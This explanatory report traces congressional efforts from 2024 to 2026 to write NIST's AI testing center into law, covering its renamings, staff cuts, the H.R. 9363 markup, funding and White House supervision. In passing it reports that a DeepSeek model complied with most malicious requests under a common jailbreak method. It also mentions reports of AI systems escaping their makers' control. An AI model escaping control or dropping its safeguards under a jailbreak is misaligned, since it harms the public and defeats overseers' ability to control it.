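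Cruz's larger argument, in *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, was about regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He said that AI companies exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and applauded a new bureaucracy that would protect them from smaller competitors. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and expected heavy regulation to help China. He wanted Congress to address specific harms, such as fake explicit images of real people.

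The October letter gives this argument some support, since nearly every large AI company signed it. But so did Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which distribute AI models for others to use freely and would have much to lose from rules written for the largest firms. Neither bill let the institute license a model, block a release or fine anyone. Its voluntary guidance might still have become burdensome, but only if other agencies or courts had decided to adopt it, as some states have since done with the AI RMF. Cruz's claim that the dangers were theoretical is weaker now that AI systems have carried out serious cyberattacks in government tests.

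### Why neither bill passed

The sponsors' best hope was to attach the text to the annual defense bill, an approach that had worked in 2020. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, discussed adding a package of AI measures to a bill that had to pass. The defense bill that negotiators released in December did not include the package, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

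Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, saying they had walked away after winning the November election. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) also reported that a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, had kept AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the institute as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach. He had proposed replacing the Senate bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, but no other senator supported that amendment. Republicans were about to control the White House and both chambers, so they had little reason to write a Biden-era office into law in the last weeks of the session.

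Young said that nobody had ever given him a substantive objection to the bill, and that he was "happy to call it something else". He planned to introduce it again in 2025.

Congress also had very little time to pass either bill. The Congressional Budget Office sent the committee its cost estimate for the House bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), on December 18, 2024. Cantwell's committee formally reported the Senate bill the same day. Both bills died when the Congress ended in early January.

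The House's bipartisan AI task force, which Obernolte led with Lieu, published its final report in December 2024, too late to help either bill. The report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Obernolte later singled out some of these, including better ways of evaluating AI systems and more computing power for researchers. The report also favored a role for NIST in setting AI standards, and Obernolte later used it as a basis for another attempt to codify the testing center.

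### Staff cuts and the DeepSeek hearing in 2025

The new administration's plans to shrink the federal workforce soon affected NIST. Press reports in February 2025 said the agency was preparing to dismiss 497 probationary employees, most of them recent hires with fewer job protections. The institute looked especially exposed because it was little more than a year old. In early March NIST dismissed 73 people, about 15 percent of the reported number, but other employees left under the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February.

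On April 8, 2025, the Research and Technology Subcommittee, by then chaired by Obernolte, held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones. The witnesses were Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation; Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies; Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University; and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science policy. The subcommittee could ask how DeepSeek had caught up and what that meant for American research, but it could not change the chip export controls that come up in most arguments about DeepSeek.

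In the fall of 2025, the testing center published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The instruction to evaluate Chinese models came from the White House's AI Action Plan, not from the subcommittee.

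### The new name and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that regulation and censorship had been justified as national security. The center would be industry's main government contact for testing and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and oppose what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

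The center continued much of the institute's work under the new name. It kept its voluntary agreements with companies and went on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Obernolte said it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, MeriTalk reported. His 2024 bill had removed "safety" from the name and directed the center to assess threats to national security. The biggest differences were in international work, where the institute had been trying to build a common approach to safety, and in the new administration's hostility to treating misinformation or bias as safety problems.

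The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the renamed center a good deal to do. It was to:

- test advanced American models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers
- evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions
- examine the risks of using foreign AI in critical infrastructure
- help other agencies evaluate AI systems, and hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods

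The plan also called for the center to help research how AI models work and how to control them. It could not appropriate money for any of the center's new tasks or give them a basis in law. The center, which had just lost its director and was part of a shrinking agency, therefore took on more work with no more security than before.

When Kratsios appeared before the full committee in January 2026, Lofgren broadly supported the plan but thought it did too little about the risks of AI, according to McKenzie. Stevens was angrier about NIST's losses. "We're losing talent and institutional knowledge," she said, while the country was supposed to be leading on AI. Kratsios answered that the president had always treated AI research as a priority in his efforts to "right-size" the budget.

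Kratsios and Obernolte both wanted Congress to codify the center. Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. Obernolte valued its model evaluations because they could give the agencies that regulate medicine, transport or finance tools for judging AI in their own fields. He told the hearing it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a new agency, and promised a bill to give the center a long-term mission.

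## The 2026 bill to put the testing center into law

Obernolte made that promise on January 14, 2026, at a hearing of the Research and Technology Subcommittee. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) shows that Kratsios was the only witness. Babin and Lofgren joined the subcommittee's members in questioning him. At the time, Obernolte expected to write the testing center into law through a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. In June he also introduced a separate bill for the center, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which the full committee approved with no votes against. That year the center lost two directors, stopped publishing its test results and got its third name.

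### The January hearing

Democrats used much of their time to ask about NIST's budget and staff. Stevens said that the fiscal 2026 budget "slashed NIST funding by $325 million" and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory programs, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). She was describing the administration's request, which Congress was on course to reject. FedScoop reported that the administration continued to push for significant cuts to science agencies after the request failed.

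Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who once worked at OSTP, said NIST had already fired more than 400 people and asked why. Kratsios replied that he was not familiar with the firings, but that any organization wants "the team that can best execute" its goals. Subramanyam's figure is far higher than the 73 dismissals of March 2025, so it probably includes people who took the government's offer to resign.

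Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, asked Kratsios about the READ AI Models Act, a bill she had introduced with Obernolte. It would have NIST design standard documents describing an AI model's performance and risks, which she compared to nutrition labels. Kratsios was open to the idea but complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. He argued that most businesses would use models adapted to their own field and trained on data that the frontier developers never had. He thought NIST could help most by working out how to measure models in general, so that a bank or a hospital could test its own.

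Obernolte's bill concentrates on work that very few organizations can do, such as running a classified test of whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. Kratsios is probably right about where most AI will be used, but a bank has its own reasons to test a lending model and can hire someone to do it.

### What the bill would do

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 18 with Foushee, Babin and two other Republicans. It would amend the 2020 act that ordered NIST's risk framework. The draft the House printed on June 16 would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, and three months to appoint its director. The new name would replace "standards" with "security" but keep the initials CAISI.

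The director's main duties would be to:

- make voluntary agreements with developers to test frontier systems for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- evaluate systems from foreign adversaries as well as American ones, and compare their capabilities
- improve defenses against the theft of models, tampering, and "jailbreaks", in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards
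- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards for testing and securing AI, and check whether developers adopt them

The bill leaves the definition of a frontier system to the director, who has 180 days to publish one and can update it later. This is sensible because any threshold written into law would soon be out of date, but a director who wanted to avoid trouble could define the term so narrowly that the center would have little to test.

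Like Obernolte's 2024 bill, the draft would bar any government from using information a company shared with the center to regulate the related activity, with no exception for national security. The center would also need the developer's consent to publish that information. It would have no regulatory power, and its director could choose whether to publish its evaluations.

The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The limit applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also covers the center's ordinary employees, so it could be read strictly as a limit of 15 on the whole staff. Obernolte treated it as a limit on the experts alone and still thought it was a problem.

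The draft would also give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and allow the director to send assessments directly to OSTP and the National Security Council. The secretary could study whether the center should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department. All of these provisions would expire five years after the bill became law.

### The June markup

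The full committee approved the bill 29-0 on June 25, after adopting a substitute text from Obernolte that made technical changes. House Science Committee Republicans list three further amendments, all from Democrats, that passed by voice vote. One, from Bill Foster of Illinois, added standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Another, from Foushee, added research on explainability and interpretability.

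An amendment by George Whitesides of California had the center follow trends in autonomous AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. If such systems become good enough, AI could improve much faster than it does with human researchers, and the government would want to know early. The amendment closely resembles Brockman's 2018 proposal for measuring progress in AI.

Foushee withdrew an amendment that would have added assessments of AI's safety for children. Lofgren withdrew one on appropriations and the reimbursement of loans, and Obernolte withdrew two, on money and hiring.

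H.R. 9363 was one of ten bills the committee approved that day, along with the CREATE AI Act. Seven of the ten would give NIST new work, though the administration wanted to cut the agency's budget. Besides running the center, NIST would write guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI, develop the model documents McBride wanted, and support ways to identify AI-made content. It would also collect reports of flaws in AI systems, describe the skills that AI jobs require, and improve measurements of the energy and water that data centers use. In *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, Babin said the package "promotes responsible innovation, and bolsters our national security".

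Only two of the bills drew any opposition in the final votes, from one member each, but there was more disagreement at the markup than those votes suggest. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted NIST to study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. Roll Call reported that she told the committee the majority had threatened to pull the whole data center bill if she offered the amendment, so she did not offer it. Babin answered that he encouraged debate, but that members should never assume an amendment will be considered.

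### How much the center would cost

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. Full funding would double what the center gets now but only match what it received in 2024. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, the center's legal basis would expire about three months into fiscal 2032, roughly nine months before the funding authorization ends.

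Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, or $600 million over the same period. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The American center would have about a quarter of that amount at $20 million a year and somewhat more than the British institute at $100 million.

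Obernolte then withdrew the amendment. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed, and he expected to have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin also favored a higher figure, but he wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill." Obernolte also withdrew his proposal to remove the hiring limit, because nobody could yet say what the right number was.

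By 2026, the committee's Republican leaders had come to agree with Stevens that the center needed more money, but they left the bill's figure at $20 million.

### Obernolte's wider proposals

H.R. 9363 does not address the most contentious question in AI legislation, which is whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Obernolte and Trahan took up that question separately in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported. They released it in June with Subramanyam, Franklin, California Democrat Scott Peters and Indiana Republican Erin Houchin. The draft would also write the center into law and provide for monitoring AI's effects on jobs.

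The center would have much more authority under the draft than under H.R. 9363. The draft would require large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing risk and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow those plans. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would certify the auditors and receive their reports. Under H.R. 9363, a company could decline to let the center see its model.

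On July 23 Obernolte and Franklin introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose requirements vary with the developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the bill would create a single set of federal rules on what developers must disclose, how outsiders audit them, how they report incidents and how they assess the risk of a catastrophe. Like the June draft, the bill is meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

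Kratsios had made the main argument against that patchwork in January. If every state has its own AI law, he said, the large companies with the most money are best able to comply, and start-ups suffer. Obernolte wanted Congress to decide which matters belong to the federal government and leave the states free to act on the rest. Trahan, who has faced considerable criticism for supporting preemption, said the draft would address the dangers of AI "without smothering American innovation", FedScoop reported.

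Lofgren argued at the January hearing that Congress should not block state protections while passing none of its own. She did not defend every state proposal, and noted that California's governor had vetoed one that went too far. She also entered into the record a bipartisan letter from 36 state attorneys general opposing hasty preemption. She aimed her argument at Trump's December 2025 order, which offered nothing to replace the state laws it targeted. The argument is weaker against the Great American AI Act, which would impose federal duties on the largest developers.

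A more practical concern is that the draft would suspend state laws while relying on the center to decide who is fit to audit the world's most advanced AI companies. In 2026 the center was not capable of doing that job.

### The White House and the center

In April 2026 the center hired a director, who was out within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head took over as acting director. The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. In August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

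Meanwhile, the White House wanted more testing. In June Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, with early access for the government. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies to agree to a voluntary safety pact and "tremendous self-policing". The administration did not explain how it would monitor compliance.

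On September 29 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. By September 30 NIST had retitled its AI overview page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. By October 12 the testing center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order very likely prompted the center's new name, whether or not it renamed the center directly.

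The new name is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, and the center tests existing models. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some federal agencies were still using "AI" in December. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 as drafted, the center would get its fourth name in about three years.

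A change in who supervises the center's staff could matter more. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. On November 8, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials who said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

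Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy on such powerful technology. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Its statement mentioned a new Super Intelligence Force, a risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and American leadership, but gave no reason for the arrangement.

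The center was never very independent of the administration, since it is part of the Commerce Department and Lutnick had already renamed and redirected it in 2025. But its usefulness depends on whether companies and the public believe its results. Babin had praised NIST at the January hearing for "independent model evaluations that the private sector can trust", and Kratsios had wanted to "depoliticize NIST as much as possible." Reporting to the White House makes both goals harder to achieve. Ending publication may do even more damage, because outside experts can check a published test no matter who oversaw it.

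H.R. 9363 would help only a little with these problems. It would put the center's place within NIST into law, so a president could not close it or formally move it elsewhere without Congress. But the director would still decide what to publish, and the June draft would not stop the White House from supervising the staff informally. The draft's direct channel to the National Security Council might be useful in an emergency, but it could also make such supervision easier.

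### After the November election

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee's June vote. The bill will expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats will then gain the power to issue subpoenas. On November 4, the day after the election, Lofgren announced her bid to chair the Science Committee. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026), she called for "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" and promised legal protections for federal science programs. She told FedScoop that her priorities had always had bipartisan support in the committee, though the politics around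 AI could make AI bills harder to pass than bills on quantum technology or fusion.

Before the election, the committee's Democrats already hoped to work on bipartisan legislation while reversing what they regarded as the administration's damage to science, according to Daniel (2026) in *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress' House Science Committee*. As chair, Lofgren could require the Commerce Department to hand over documents on why the center stopped publishing and whom its staff answer to. The department can also expect other investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats have chosen as the next speaker, promised on November 23 to examine Lutnick's conduct in a dispute involving the chipmaker Nvidia.

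The committee usually fills its subcommittee posts at the start of a new Congress, so Obernolte's successor as subcommittee chair may not be known until early 2027.
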